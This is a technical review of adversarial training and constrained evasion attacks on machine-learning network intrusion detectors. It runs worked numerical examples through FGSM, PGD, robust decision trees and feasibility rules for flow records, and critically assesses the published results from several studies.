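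Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a collapse in robustness at intervals of 100 batches. Within one interval, accuracy against PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Moving the weights along the path from the robust model to the collapsed one changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, so the loss gave almost no signal to correct the collapse. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Pan's remedy resets the weights to this average whenever accuracy against PGD on held-out data drops. It prevented collapse in every run, but only when combined with extra loss terms that keep clean and adversarial outputs close together. With plain FGSM training, the average eventually drifts too, and the reset fails.

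Researchers still disagree about the cause of catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that a model has learned to associate with an answer. On this account, the FGSM perturbation itself reveals the label, which would explain why accuracy against FGSM can exceed what real robustness would allow.

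All of these experiments used images. Flow detectors are usually much smaller networks with fewer inputs, and they may collapse less often or in other ways. Even so, good results against FGSM are weak evidence that an FGSM-trained detector is robust, and a careless PGD test can be just as misleading. In Pan's experiment, a model had 86% accuracy against PGD with three small steps, but ten steps defeated it.

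Step size matters on flow data too. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that ten PGD steps of 0.01 did less damage than FGSM to a small neural network on UNSW-NB15, a public intrusion dataset. They attribute this to the projection step, but a simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of their largest perturbation budget. With steps of 0.05 or more, PGD did more damage than FGSM.

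### Robust training for tree ensembles

Alternating between attacks and model updates does not work directly for random forests and XGBoost, because they have no useful gradient and their trees don't change once built. The simplest alternative is to retrain them on perturbed examples generated against a surrogate neural network or by an attack that needs only the model's outputs.

Rajhans and Khawarev used Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. They added altered copies equal to 25% of the training data and rebuilt the models. On UNSW-NB15, a random forest's accuracy, averaged over budgets up to 0.3 standard deviations, rose from 18% to 34%, but at 0.3 it was only 7%. On a set of phishing web addresses, XGBoost improved from 37% to 76%, while the random forest got slightly worse.

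Kantchelian and colleagues added adversarial examples during boosting, generating them against the current ensemble at each round and training the next tree on them. The resulting ensemble was better at withstanding attacks that change only a few features, but more vulnerable to attacks limited in other ways. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* that the early trees never see the later examples and remain in the final model as weak points.

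Chen and colleagues instead changed how trees choose their thresholds. An ordinary tree picks the threshold that best separates the classes in the training data. A robust tree assumes that any record within ε of a candidate threshold could fall on either side, and scores the threshold by the worst outcome. For example, if mean packet size has a range of 1,500 bytes and ε is 0.05 of that range, a threshold of 80 bytes leaves every flow averaging between 5 and 155 bytes able to land on either side. The tree would probably reject that threshold even if it separated the unaltered flows perfectly.

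Finding the exact worst outcome becomes impractical with many records, so for boosted trees Chen and colleagues check four cases: no record moves, all nearby records move left, all move right, or they swap sides. *Treant* (2019) applies the min-max objective more directly to the tree's loss, but its running time grows quickly. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) presents GROOT, which calculates the worst case with a formula and runs about 100 times faster than *Treant*.

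As an invented example of the calculation, suppose a threshold puts 80 benign flows on the left, and 40 benign and 60 malicious flows on the right. If 40 of the malicious flows are close enough to cross the threshold, the attacker does best by moving all 40. Each side then has two benign flows for every malicious one, the same ratio as before the split, so the threshold is useless against that attacker and GROOT will choose another.

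Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared methods that change the split rule, the boosting loss or the training data. Their six datasets included malware and payment fraud but no network traffic. On the fraud data, an ordinary random forest had 77% clean accuracy but only 10% under attack, while GROOT had 77% clean accuracy and 76% under attack. A solver checked every possible change within the perturbation budget, so these figures do not depend on the strength of a particular attack. However, the budget was tiny, at about 0.00015 on the fraud data. Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can look robust by predicting the most common class for nearly everything.

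### Which flows to perturb, and how far

Standard adversarial training perturbs samples from every class. Vos and Verwer argue that in security only malicious samples should be perturbed, since a legitimate sender has no reason to make an email look like spam. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, follow the same reasoning and alter only botnet flows when they test botnet detectors.

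In the linear model, perturbing only malicious flows lets the attacker close a gap of ε between the classes instead of 2ε, so at ε = 0.05 a difference of 60 packets is still useful. But the boundary moves towards benign traffic, because training shifts malicious flows closer to benign ones and leaves the benign flows in place. With one feature and equally common classes, the midpoint shifts by ε/2, or 25 packets in the example, which may produce more false alarms. Perturbing benign flows as well makes sense if the operator also fears an attacker who wants to overwhelm analysts with false alarms.

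GROOT lets developers set these rules for each feature, such as allowing duration to increase but not decrease, or forbidding changes to the protocol. A parameter sets the share of attackers expected to attempt evasion, so that the tree doesn't lose accuracy on ordinary attacks to defend against rare evasive ones. FGSM and PGD training can follow similar rules if the developer restricts S, but the perturbed examples will only be as realistic as those rules.

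Developers can also vary the strength of each example. Full PGD runs all its steps, while "friendly" adversarial training stops the attack once the detector misclassifies the record, or shortly afterwards. In the worked example, the flow evaded detection at PGD's third step, so friendly training would use that record and skip the fourth step. Friendly training requires a smaller change in the decision boundary and so tends to preserve more clean accuracy, but the detector is trained less on records near the edge of the budget.

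### Training cost and clean accuracy

Most of the extra training time comes from the inner attack. Each PGD step needs about as much computation as one ordinary training update, so seven steps plus the update take roughly eight times as long as normal training. This fits the 8 to 10 times that Dyrmishi and colleagues cite for neural networks. FGSM needs one attack step and one update, so it takes about twice as long as normal training. In Pan and Yao's tests on CIFAR-10, PGD training took 6,954 seconds and FGSM training took 1,996.

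Intrusion detectors are small enough that the extra computation for adversarial training is often manageable. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, trained a network with only two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and report 18% overhead for a method that also measures how strongly each layer reacts to a perturbation. Datasets with millions of flows require more computation, but this happens before deployment, and a detector of the same size runs just as fast on an IoT gateway.

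Robustness may require a larger detector. Mądry and colleagues found that networks needed much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images, and Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged their network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer for adversarial training. A gateway would have to do the extra computation for every flow.

Computing time varies far more among tree methods. On the fraud data, Gerlach and colleagues trained an ordinary random forest in 0.3 seconds, GROOT in 2.5 seconds, and a robust boosting method that was only slightly more accurate under attack in 47 minutes. Checking the robustness of a GROOT forest took 10 to 100 times as long as training it.

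The effect on clean accuracy varies as well. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the error rate on handwritten digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, because the altered images also reduced overfitting. Robust boosting by Chen and colleagues did not reduce accuracy on some datasets, but on one with eight features it lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 88.0%. On that dataset, the change needed to fool the model was only 1.2 to 1.6 times as large as before. Rajhans and Khawarev lost 2–4% when they added FGSM examples to the training data of their neural network.

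The effect of such a loss on an intrusion detector depends on which flows it now misclassifies. In the earlier example, the network has a million flows, 1,000 of them attacks, and the detector has a 1% false positive rate. If accuracy drops by two percentage points and all the new errors are on benign flows, the detector raises about 20,000 more false alarms on top of the original 9,990, and its precision falls from about 9% to 3%.

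## Which perturbed flow records could exist as real traffic

FGSM turned the invented 10-packet flow into a record with −40 packets, and standard adversarial training would include that record in the training data. Unlike pixels, the values in a flow record must be consistent with each other and with the protocols that carried the traffic.

### Four kinds of constraint

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues sort the rules for tabular data into four kinds: whether the attacker can change a feature, what bounds its values have, what type it is (continuous, whole-number or categorical), and how it relates to other features. The FGSM record from the worked example breaks rules of all four kinds.

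| Kind of constraint | Network example | Problem in the FGSM record |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | An attacker does not choose the size of the victim's replies | It lowers a TCP flag that the connection may need |
| Bounds | A flow has at least one packet | −40 packets |
| Types | A flag is either 0 or 1 | A flag of 0.95 |
| Relations | Mean packet size equals bytes divided by packets | 5,600 / −40 is −140 bytes, but the record has 135 |

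The attacker's position determines which features are fixed. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* assumes that attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers or how the protocol software frames the exchange. An attack can therefore change 42 features, such as the number, size and timing of sent packets, while server responses, TCP flags, protocol fields and initial window sizes stay constant. This list is sensible but simplified, because a device that sends more TCP packets usually receives more acknowledgements, which changes the reply features too.

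Limits on a perturbed flow's features can come from the network or from the training data. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019), an attack on botnet detectors, uses both. It caps TCP and UDP packets at 1,500 bytes, a network limit, and keeps each continuous feature between its minimum and maximum in the training data. The limits from the data are softer, because a botnet operator can send a longer flow than any in that data.

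Type rules matter most for categories such as the protocol. Developers usually one-hot encode these, giving each protocol its own column with a 1 if it applies and a 0 if it doesn't. At ε = 0.05, FGSM can change a TCP flow's values to 0.95 for TCP and 0.05 for UDP, which no real flow can have.

Relations between features are often the most numerous constraints. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) lists the rules for a version of CTU-13, a dataset of botnet and ordinary traffic from a Czech university. Of its 756 features, 324 are fixed, and the features must satisfy 360 relations, 34 of them non-linear. Some relations are arithmetic; for example, a minimum cannot exceed the average. Others come from the monitoring software. Chernikova and Oprea note that Zeek, a network monitor, closes a connection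 after a set period without packets, such as 30 seconds. Ten packets have nine gaps between them, so at that setting a ten-packet connection can last at most about four and a half minutes. An attacker who wants a longer connection has to send more packets.

### No way back from a record to its packets

An attacker who has found an adversarial record still needs traffic that produces it. Researchers call finding that traffic the inverse feature-mapping problem. Han, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, describe the step from traffic to features as neither invertible nor differentiable, so an attacker can't compute the traffic directly from the record or use gradients through that step to modify the traffic.

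A flow record does not identify the traffic that produced it, because different packet sequences can give the same record. For example, ten packets of 60 bytes have the same packet count, byte count and mean size as five packets of 40 bytes plus five of 80. Other records, such as one with −40 packets, match no possible traffic.

The step from packets to flow features is not differentiable, so the attacker cannot extend the gradient from the features back to the packets. The packet count jumps by whole packets, for example from 10 to 11. Timeouts cause larger jumps, because a slightly longer pause can split one record into two. FGSM can show which way the features should move, but the attacker then has to search for traffic changes that move them roughly that way.

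Changing packets to shift one flow feature also shifts features that the attacker meant to leave alone. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with Android malware in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* and named the unintended changes side-effect features. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) applies the idea to packets. An attacker who pads packets only to raise their mean size also raises the byte count, and padding beyond the maximum packet size splits packets, which raises the packet count. Because side effects do not follow the gradient, they can help or hinder the attacker.

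Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that an attack on the real object can succeed only if some feature vector that obeys the feature constraints also fools the model. Defenders can therefore rule out evasion by real traffic if they show that no record within the constraints evades the detector. This holds only if the constraints allow everything that real traffic can do, and a small ε usually excludes much of it. The search for evading records must also be complete, so a failed PGD run doesn't show that none exist.

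A record that satisfies the feature rules may still not correspond to a working attack. A record that evades the detector guarantees an attack only if the attacker can change every feature by any amount, as with pixels. Pierazzi and colleagues list further requirements that feature rules capture only partly: the attacker must be able to make the change, and the altered object must still do its job, look plausible, and survive any processing before it reaches the model. For example, a flood that waits a minute between packets may produce a valid record but no longer overload its target.

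### The worked flow under the rules

The simplest correction is to clip impossible values to the nearest bound. Clipping the packet count in the FGSM record from −40 to 0 raises the detector's probability of "malicious" from 0.387 to 0.446, still below the 0.5 needed for an alarm. But the record then has 0 packets carrying 5,600 bytes. Clipping to 1 packet instead would require a 5,600-byte packet, well over the 1,500-byte limit.

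A sender could produce two other changes. The first stays within ε = 0.05. The sender spreads the ten packets over five more seconds and pads each to 135 bytes, so the exporter counts 1,350 bytes. The second pads each packet to 500 bytes without changing the timing.

| Record | Duration | Packets | Bytes | Mean size | Flag | Within ε = 0.05 | Possible as traffic | Probability | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
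| Original | 2 s | 10 | 600 | 60 | 1 | yes | yes | 0.655 | yes |
| FGSM | 7 s | −40 | 5,600 | 135 | 0.95 | yes | no | 0.387 | no |
| FGSM, clipped | 7 s | 0 | 5,600 | 135 | 0.95 | yes | no | 0.446 | no |
| Delayed and padded to 135 bytes | 7 s | 10 | 1,350 | 135 | 1 | yes | yes | 0.505 | yes |
| Padded to 500 bytes | 2 s | 10 | 5,000 | 500 | 1 | no | yes | 0.137 | no |

The delayed and padded flow only just triggers the alarm, but no possible record within the budget evades detection. The flag must be 0 or 1, and changing it to 0 would exceed the budget, so it adds 1 to the score. The longest permitted duration subtracts 0.28 and the largest permitted mean size subtracts 0.72, which leaves exactly zero. Each packet then adds 0.006, while its 135 bytes subtract only about 0.004, so sending fewer packets brings the score closer to zero but never to it. The detector misses this flow under FGSM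 at ε = 0.05 but catches it after any change of the same size that produces a possible record.

An attacker who exceeds the ε budget can easily evade detection. Padding to about 175 bytes, with no delay, is enough, and it changes the mean size by only 1.5 times ε. Padding to 500 bytes changes it by almost six times ε, but the sender transmits just 4,400 extra bytes. The set of records within ε therefore includes many that no traffic can produce and leaves out some that traffic can easily produce.

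Impossible records can also make a defence look better than it is. On this detector, FGSM lowers the packet count of malicious flows and raises that of benign ones. A decision tree retrained on a fixed batch of such records could learn that a negative packet count means an attack. That rule would catch every altered test flow with a negative count, but it would not help detect attacks in real traffic, where packet counts are never negative.

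### How many adversarial records break the rules

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, counted invalid examples from seven standard attacks. The attacks were FGSM; BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps; PGD; DeepFool; ZOO; C&W, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model; and JSMA, which changes only a few influential features. They trained a neural network on NSL-KDD and altered only the dataset's malicious records. A filter then removed every altered record that broke their validity rules.

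Up to 80.3% of an attack's examples were invalid. C&W had the lowest invalid rate, and Grini and colleagues judged JSMA the most practical attack because it changes few features. They considered FGSM, PGD and BIM less suitable because these attacks alter every feature. After they filtered out the invalid examples, a measure they call severity fell by between 52.49% and 99.84% for most attacks. When they transferred the examples to other models, PGD's severity dropped from 48.03 to 4.27 against a random forest and from 54.38 to 0.16 against a convolutional network.

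These results support the view that unconstrained attacks exaggerate the danger, but the exact figures deserve less trust. Grini and colleagues present the work as a study of IoT security, but it uses NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up subset of a 1999 dataset with no modern IoT traffic. The findings may apply to networks of cameras and smart plugs, but the experiment did not test that.

Grini and colleagues stress numerical dependencies among duration, bytes and packets, but their published filter algorithm checks none of them. It covers only TCP records and checks that the protocol columns are consistent, that yes/no features equal 0 or 1, and that the service and connection flag suit TCP. If the flag in the worked FGSM record were 1, checks like these would accept the record despite its packet count of −40. A stricter filter would probably have rejected more examples.

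The handling of yes/no features could have pushed the count the other way. Grini and colleagues describe rounding these features to the nearest whole number, but their algorithm casts them to integers, which in Python turns 0.95 into 0. If FGSM had lowered a TCP record's protocol column to 0.95, the record would no longer count as TCP, and the filter would discard it, whereas rounding would have kept it.

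They also never define severity. In their transfer test, severity rose from 35.39 to 44.13 after filtering for one of the 42 combinations of model and attack, JSMA against a nearest-neighbour classifier. Removing examples could not raise severity if it were a share of all the original examples, so the figures before and after filtering probably have different denominators.

Most importantly, filtering leaves only the valid records from attacks that were not designed to follow the rules. An attacker who knows the rules would look for valid records from the start, so the drop in severity is poor evidence that a detector is safe from such an attacker.

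Many experiments do not check validity. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, reviewed earlier attacks and found that several did not explain how they preserved the dependencies between features. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, changed standardised features on two intrusion datasets, one of them from IoT devices, without any rules to keep the records feasible. They therefore describe the result as a vulnerability of the model and do not claim that every altered record could be real traffic.

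### Learning the rules from data

Writing hundreds of rules by hand is slow, so some researchers extract them from the dataset. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) started from "primary features", whose values limit the values of other features. For NSL-KDD, they chose the transport protocol as the primary feature. Their method permits a feature for a protocol if at least one training record contains both. It permits 112 features for TCP, 27 for UDP and 29 for ICMP, the protocol used by "ping", so an attacker can alter far more features of TCP flows.

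Sheatsley and colleagues added the rules to a version of JSMA that can raise or lower each feature. If the attack changes a UDP flow's service from TFTP to FTP, which runs over TCP, the algorithm switches the protocol to TCP and zeroes every feature that TCP does not permit. The attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time, and in one typical run it changed about four features per record. They concluded that constraints did not appear to make this kind of data robust.

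Their rules don't fully support that conclusion. Each rule links the protocol to one other feature, so no rule can require that byte count, packet count and mean packet size be consistent. A protocol-compliant record may also describe a different attack from the original. Their algorithm often changed the service to IRC, a chat protocol, because IRC flows in NSL-KDD are mostly benign, but an exploit aimed at a file server does not work against a chat server.

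To address the second problem, they reran JSMA but blocked it from changing randomly chosen features. The success rate began to fall clearly when the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 features, and it was still just under 50% with five. But they chose the features at random, whereas real attackers control a particular group, mostly the size and timing of what they send. The test also used only the records of each attack type that the model classified most clearly.

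A follow-up by Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), reached a more optimistic conclusion. They started with every possible rule of a certain form and deleted each one that any real record broke. If the data contain SSH only over TCP, NTP only over UDP, and DNS over both, the surviving rules allow only those pairings. For continuous features, they first grouped the values into ranges. The number of candidate rules grows so fast with the number of features that they reduced NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11, which still left 5,330 rules.

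Up to 82% of PGD's examples broke the learned rules. Sheatsley and colleagues then used a constraint solver to try to repair each invalid record by changing up to a fifth of its features. On a dataset of phishing websites, this restored 34% of the model's accuracy. They counted records that the solver could not repair as correctly classified, so failed repairs can account for part of such a gain. In early trials that enforced the rules at every step of the attack, the valid region around a record sometimes shrank to small, separate patches.

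The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. PGD breaks many rules because it changes nearly every feature, while JSMA changes only a few and breaks hardly any. In the follow-up, an attack that changed one feature at a time broke the rules in at most 10% of cases after ten steps, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of the one-feature attack's examples. Constraints seem to hamper attacks that change nearly every feature at once much more than attacks that choose their features carefully.

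Learned rules can also reject attacks that are possible, since about 1.7% of the genuine NSL-KDD test records broke them. To keep altered attacks recognisable, Sheatsley and colleagues also held each feature within the range observed for its class, such as the high packet rates of a flood. That is a reasonable precaution, but it can exclude a slower flood that a botnet operator runs from more devices.

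### How attacks comply with the rules

Keeping a feature fixed is the easiest constraint to enforce, because the attack can skip that feature when it perturbs the record. To enforce other constraints, attacks use penalties, repairs or linked updates, and several attacks combine these methods.

A penalty measures how far a record is from obeying a rule. The 2021 attack by Simonetto and colleagues, called C-PGD, translates each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record complies:

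- For a bound a ≤ b, the penalty is max(0, a − b). The rule that a flow has at least one packet gives the FGSM record a penalty of 1 − (−40) = 41.
- For an equality a = b, it is |a − b|. If bytes must equal packets times mean size, the penalty is |5,600 − (−40 × 135)| = 11,000.
- For a list of permitted values, it is the distance to the nearest one. A flag of 0.95 has a penalty of 0.05.

With these raw numbers, the penalty for breaking the byte rule would far outweigh the others, so scaling matters here too. C-PGD works on features scaled to between 0 and 1. The attack subtracts the sum of the penalties from the classifier's loss and follows the gradient of the result, so it gains little from a step that fools the detector but breaks the rules.

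A repair corrects the record after it has been perturbed. The simplest version appears in *Robust Semi-Supervised Temporal Intrusion Detection for Adversarial Cloud Networks* (2026), where the attack clips and normalises features so that values are non-negative, rates are bounded, and packet counts are consistent with byte volumes, then discards whatever remains invalid. Simonetto and colleagues' later gradient attack, part of *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, repairs the record after every step by recalculating any feature that a rule defines as a formula of others. With ten packets of 135 bytes, it would replace FGSM's 5,600 bytes with 1,350 and lose the benefit of the extra bytes.

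Linked updates avoid most of the damage in the first place. Chernikova and Oprea group dependent features into families, each with a representative, which for traffic is the number of packets sent. At each step their attack does the following:

1. It finds the modifiable feature with the largest gradient and looks up its family.
2. It changes the representative in the direction that favours evasion.
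3. It recalculates the rest of the family, such as bytes, duration, minimum and maximum, and keeps ratios like bytes per packet within their permitted range.
4. If the record has moved too far from the original, it halves the change to the representative and tries again.

The attacker in *FENCE* may only add traffic, to avoid breaking the malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues, who compared constrained attacks on tabular data, count *FENCE* among those that handle the widest range of constraints. However, someone has to define its feature families for each new feature set. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) describes a similar approach for attacks that apply one perturbation to many flows. It groups features and recalculates the dependent ones.

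The choice of attack method can decide the result. In a 2021 experiment on CTU-13, Simonetto and colleagues attacked a neural network using perturbed versions of 389 botnet records that it had classified correctly. PGD fooled the network every time, but none of its records satisfied the 360 relations. When they used a solver to repair PGD's output, every record became valid and the network detected them all. C-PGD, like PGD, produced no valid records, which Simonetto and colleagues attribute to hundreds of penalties pulling the gradient in different directions.

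They then tried a genetic search. It starts from copies of the original record, which already obeys the rules, then mutates and recombines them, keeping the versions that best combine evasion, small changes and valid features. The search fooled the same network with valid records in all 389 cases, but succeeded on only 5.41% of records against a random forest. Testing with C-PGD alone would have made the neural network look perfectly robust to constrained attacks.

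## Tests in which training and attack use the same kind of perturbation

In the easiest test of adversarial training, researchers add examples from one attack to the training data, then measure accuracy on further examples from the same attack. Debicha, Debatty and colleagues (2021) examined the defence against FGSM, PGD and BIM in *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*. They believed theirs was the first such study of intrusion detectors, but Alatawi's review cites one from 2019, in which Martins and colleagues tested six classifiers against four attacks and found that adversarial training made them more robust. Most of the other studies in the review also found a benefit, though Piplai and colleagues found little for a GAN-based classifier under FGSM.

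### FGSM and XGBoost on IoT flows

Gurung and colleagues ran a typical test of this kind on IoT data. They used NF-ToN-IoT-v2, a NetFlow version of ToN-IoT with about 13 million flows in ten classes, one benign and nine malicious. After min-max scaling, they trained XGBoost on about 9.1 million flows and tested it on 3.9 million.

The XGBoost detector classified 95.4% of the unaltered test flows correctly, but only 39.4% after FGSM had altered them. Gurung and colleagues then made FGSM examples from the training flows, kept the correct labels, and trained XGBoost again on these examples and the original flows. This is adversarial retraining rather than adversarial training. The retrained detector classified 95.3% of unaltered flows and 94.5% of altered flows correctly.

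Results by class are less even:

| Class | Test flows | Recall on unaltered flows | Recall after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,080,385 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Scanning | 900,651 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Injection | 198,140 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Man-in-the-middle | 2,317 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Ransomware | 1,007 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Recall on man-in-the-middle flows, already the lowest, dropped slightly further. Gurung and colleagues say retraining improved ransomware detection, but ransomware recall is lower in the second set of results.

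The two recall columns probably describe different detectors on different data. The first column's overall accuracy is 95.44%, not the 95.3% reported for the retrained detector on unaltered flows, so that column probably describes the original detector. The second column's accuracy matches the retrained detector's score on altered flows. If so, the benign recall of 0.96 means that the retrained detector labeled about 43,000 benign flows as attacks after FGSM had altered them. Neither column gives the retrained detector's false positive rate on unaltered benign flows, which would be more useful.

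The drop to 39.4% is also hard to interpret, because some of the errors may be attacks that the detector flagged as the wrong type. A detector that labelled every flow benign would score 27.4%, the share of benign flows in the test set. Gurung and colleagues publish no per-class results for the original detector under attack, so readers cannot calculate how many malicious flows passed as benign.

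### Four missing details

Gurung and colleagues leave out four details that decide what the recovery to 94.5% means.

They do not explain how they obtained the gradient that FGSM needs, which measures how the loss changes with the features of a flow. A tree ensemble such as XGBoost does not provide this gradient, since the gradients it computes during training measure how the loss changes with the model's output. They may have used a surrogate neural network or a numerical estimate. If they used a surrogate, the attack would have searched for the surrogate's weak points, and the retrained XGBoost's own weak points would remain untested.

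They also give no value for ε. After min-max scaling, even a small ε could move a record across many of the trees' thresholds. The drop in accuracy could therefore come from a small perturbation or a very large one, and the retrained detector's 94.5% applies only to the perturbation size they used.

It is also unclear which features the attack changed. Gurung and colleagues list IP addresses, ports and protocols among the dataset's key features and do not mention removing them. If FGSM changed every column, it shifted addresses and protocol numbers by fractions, producing values that no real traffic could have.

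Finally, they do not report running a new attack on the retrained detector. They describe applying FGSM to the test data before retraining, and the simplest reading is that they reused those altered flows afterwards. If the gradients came from an unchanged surrogate, repeating the attack would have produced identical flows anyway.

### Eight attacks, all of them in the training data

Alatawi ran a broader and better documented test on 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several NetFlow datasets from conventional and IoT networks. About 82% of the flows were benign. Alatawi altered only malicious flows and counted an attack as successful only if the detector labelled the altered flow benign.

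Alatawi generated every adversarial example on the same surrogate neural network, using eight attacks: FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, JSMA, ZOO, HopSkipJump and two versions of C&W. The attacks produced 820,903 altered flows for training and 205,224 for testing, and all eight appear in both sets. The defended models had a third label, "adversarial", in addition to "normal" and "attack".

The best defence was an ensemble of LightGBM models trained on these examples, which cut the average attack success rate to 0.03. The starting rate is 0.41 in the abstract but 0.56 in the results section. The recall figures support 0.56. On average, the undefended models caught 87% of the 230,879 unaltered attacks in the test set and 67% of altered and unaltered attacks together, so they missed about 55% of the altered ones.

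Both figures are averages over undefended models, including weak ones such as naive Bayes and linear classifiers, so neither is the fairest baseline for the 0.03, which belongs to an ensemble built from the model that did best after retraining. Undefended LightGBM is a fairer baseline, and the same calculation gives it an attack success rate of about 0.25. Adversarial training and ensembling together therefore cut the rate from roughly 0.25 to 0.03, which is still a large improvement.

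Ensembling alone did not help against the strongest attacks. Against ensembles without adversarial training, PGD succeeded on 98% of altered flows and FGSM on 95%. Against individual models retrained on adversarial examples, these rates were 5% and 3%. Retraining worked poorly against some other attacks, even though their examples were in the training data. ZOO still succeeded 44% of the time. One version of C&W succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 9% against the ensembles without adversarial training.

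The final average of 0.03 hides a similar gap. The adversarially trained ensemble stopped every example from seven of the eight attacks but missed 27% of those from ZOO. Those misses account for the entire average, and an attacker who could choose among the eight would use ZOO.

Alatawi acknowledges that the test measures transfer from one surrogate in feature space, covers only attacks that the models saw in training, and doesn't show that the altered flows could exist as packets. Alatawi doesn't report ε, saying only that the software library that generated the attacks had a "consistent" configuration.

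### Neural networks on UNSW-NB15

Two recent studies trained neural networks with PGD on UNSW-NB15, which simulates an enterprise network rather than an IoT one. Both used hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, scaled the features to z-scores, and gradually increased ε over 20 epochs (curriculum training).

Heydari and Nyarko (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection: A Novel Adversarially Trained Neural Network Approach*, raised ε to 0.2 standard deviations. They added two loss terms that keep the network's gradients and last hidden layer similar for a flow and its altered version. Nasir and colleagues raised ε to 0.3 and added a separate penalty for each layer, based on how strongly its activations react to a perturbation. They also trained their own version of Heydari and Nyarko's method for comparison.

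| Study | Data | Model | Attack in training | Attack in test | ε in test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurung and colleagues | NF-ToN-IoT-v2 | XGBoost | FGSM | FGSM | not stated | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| Alatawi | NF-UQ-NIDS | LightGBM ensemble | Eight attacks on a surrogate | The same eight | not stated | not stated separately | 98% balanced accuracy on altered and unaltered flows together |
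| Heydari and Nyarko | UNSW-NB15 | Neural network | PGD | PGD; FGSM | 0.15 | 86.0% | 83.7%; 80.5% |
| Nasir and colleagues, their version of Heydari and Nyarko's method | UNSW-NB15 | Neural network | PGD | PGD; FGSM | 0.3 | 94.9% | 28.7%; 27.0% |
| Nasir and colleagues, layer-wise penalty | UNSW-NB15 | Neural network | PGD | PGD; FGSM | 0.3 | 95.0% | 33.2%; 31.5% |

The same defence on the same dataset scored 83.7% in one study and 28.7% in the other. The perturbation budgets explain part of the gap, and they differ by more than the table suggests. Heydari and Nyarko ran PGD for ten steps of 0.01 from the unaltered flow, so no feature could move by more than 0.10, whatever the value of ε. Their results reflect this limit, with accuracy under PGD at 83.70% for both ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.15. The same limit applied during training, so the network was probably never trained on a change larger than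 0.10.

FGSM has no such limit, because it takes the whole budget in one step. At a budget of 0.10, the network's accuracy under FGSM was 83.8%, almost the same as under PGD. At 0.15, beyond the range covered in training, accuracy fell modestly to 80.5%, so the network held up against an attack it hadn't trained on. But accuracy fell by 1.4 points between 0.05 and 0.10 and by 3.3 points between 0.10 and 0.15, so the decline was speeding up at the largest budget tested.

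PGD training seems to account for most of the gain. Under PGD attack, an ordinary neural network fell to 46.5%, while a version trained with PGD but without either of the added loss terms reached 82.3%, within two points of the best configuration.

However, accuracy is a poor summary of this detector. Its precision of 0.83, recall of 0.98 and accuracy of 86.0% on unaltered flows imply that about 63% of the test flows were attacks and that it raised an alarm on roughly a third of the benign ones. The random forest in the same study raised false alarms on well under a tenth of them. A network that flags so much traffic as malicious will catch most altered attacks partly for that reason.

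Accuracy is misleading in the opposite direction for the study's Transformer, a larger neural network without adversarial training. Its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 62.0% under PGD at ε = 0.15, but its recall stayed at 0.92, so it missed no more attacks than before. The drop came from benign flows, which PGD also altered and the Transformer then flagged as attacks. The adversarially trained network's recall under PGD was 0.95, only three percentage points higher.

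Nasir and colleagues report a 16.4% relative gain in accuracy over the earlier method under FGSM, from 27.0% to 31.5%. The network still misclassified more than two-thirds of the attacked flows, whereas random guessing would get about half right because the task has only two classes.

Their account of why the layer-wise penalty works also conflicts with its formula. The penalty multiplies each layer's vulnerability score by a weight. Training adjusts these weights along with the rest of the network to lower the total loss, and the easiest way to do that is to make them negative. Over 20 epochs, both weights fell steadily from 1 to about −19. A negative weight rewards a layer for reacting strongly to perturbations, so any real improvement probably came from another part of the method.

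PGD did slightly less damage than FGSM to both of their adversarially trained networks, which usually means that the PGD test was too weak. They used the same ten steps of 0.01, which add up to only 0.1 against a budget of 0.3, although their formula starts each search at a random point within the budget. Raj and colleagues, who took enough steps to cross the whole budget, found that PGD did more damage than FGSM, as expected, to undefended detectors of IoT flows. At ε = 0.1, one of their neural networks had 49.5% accuracy under FGSM and 28.7% under PGD.

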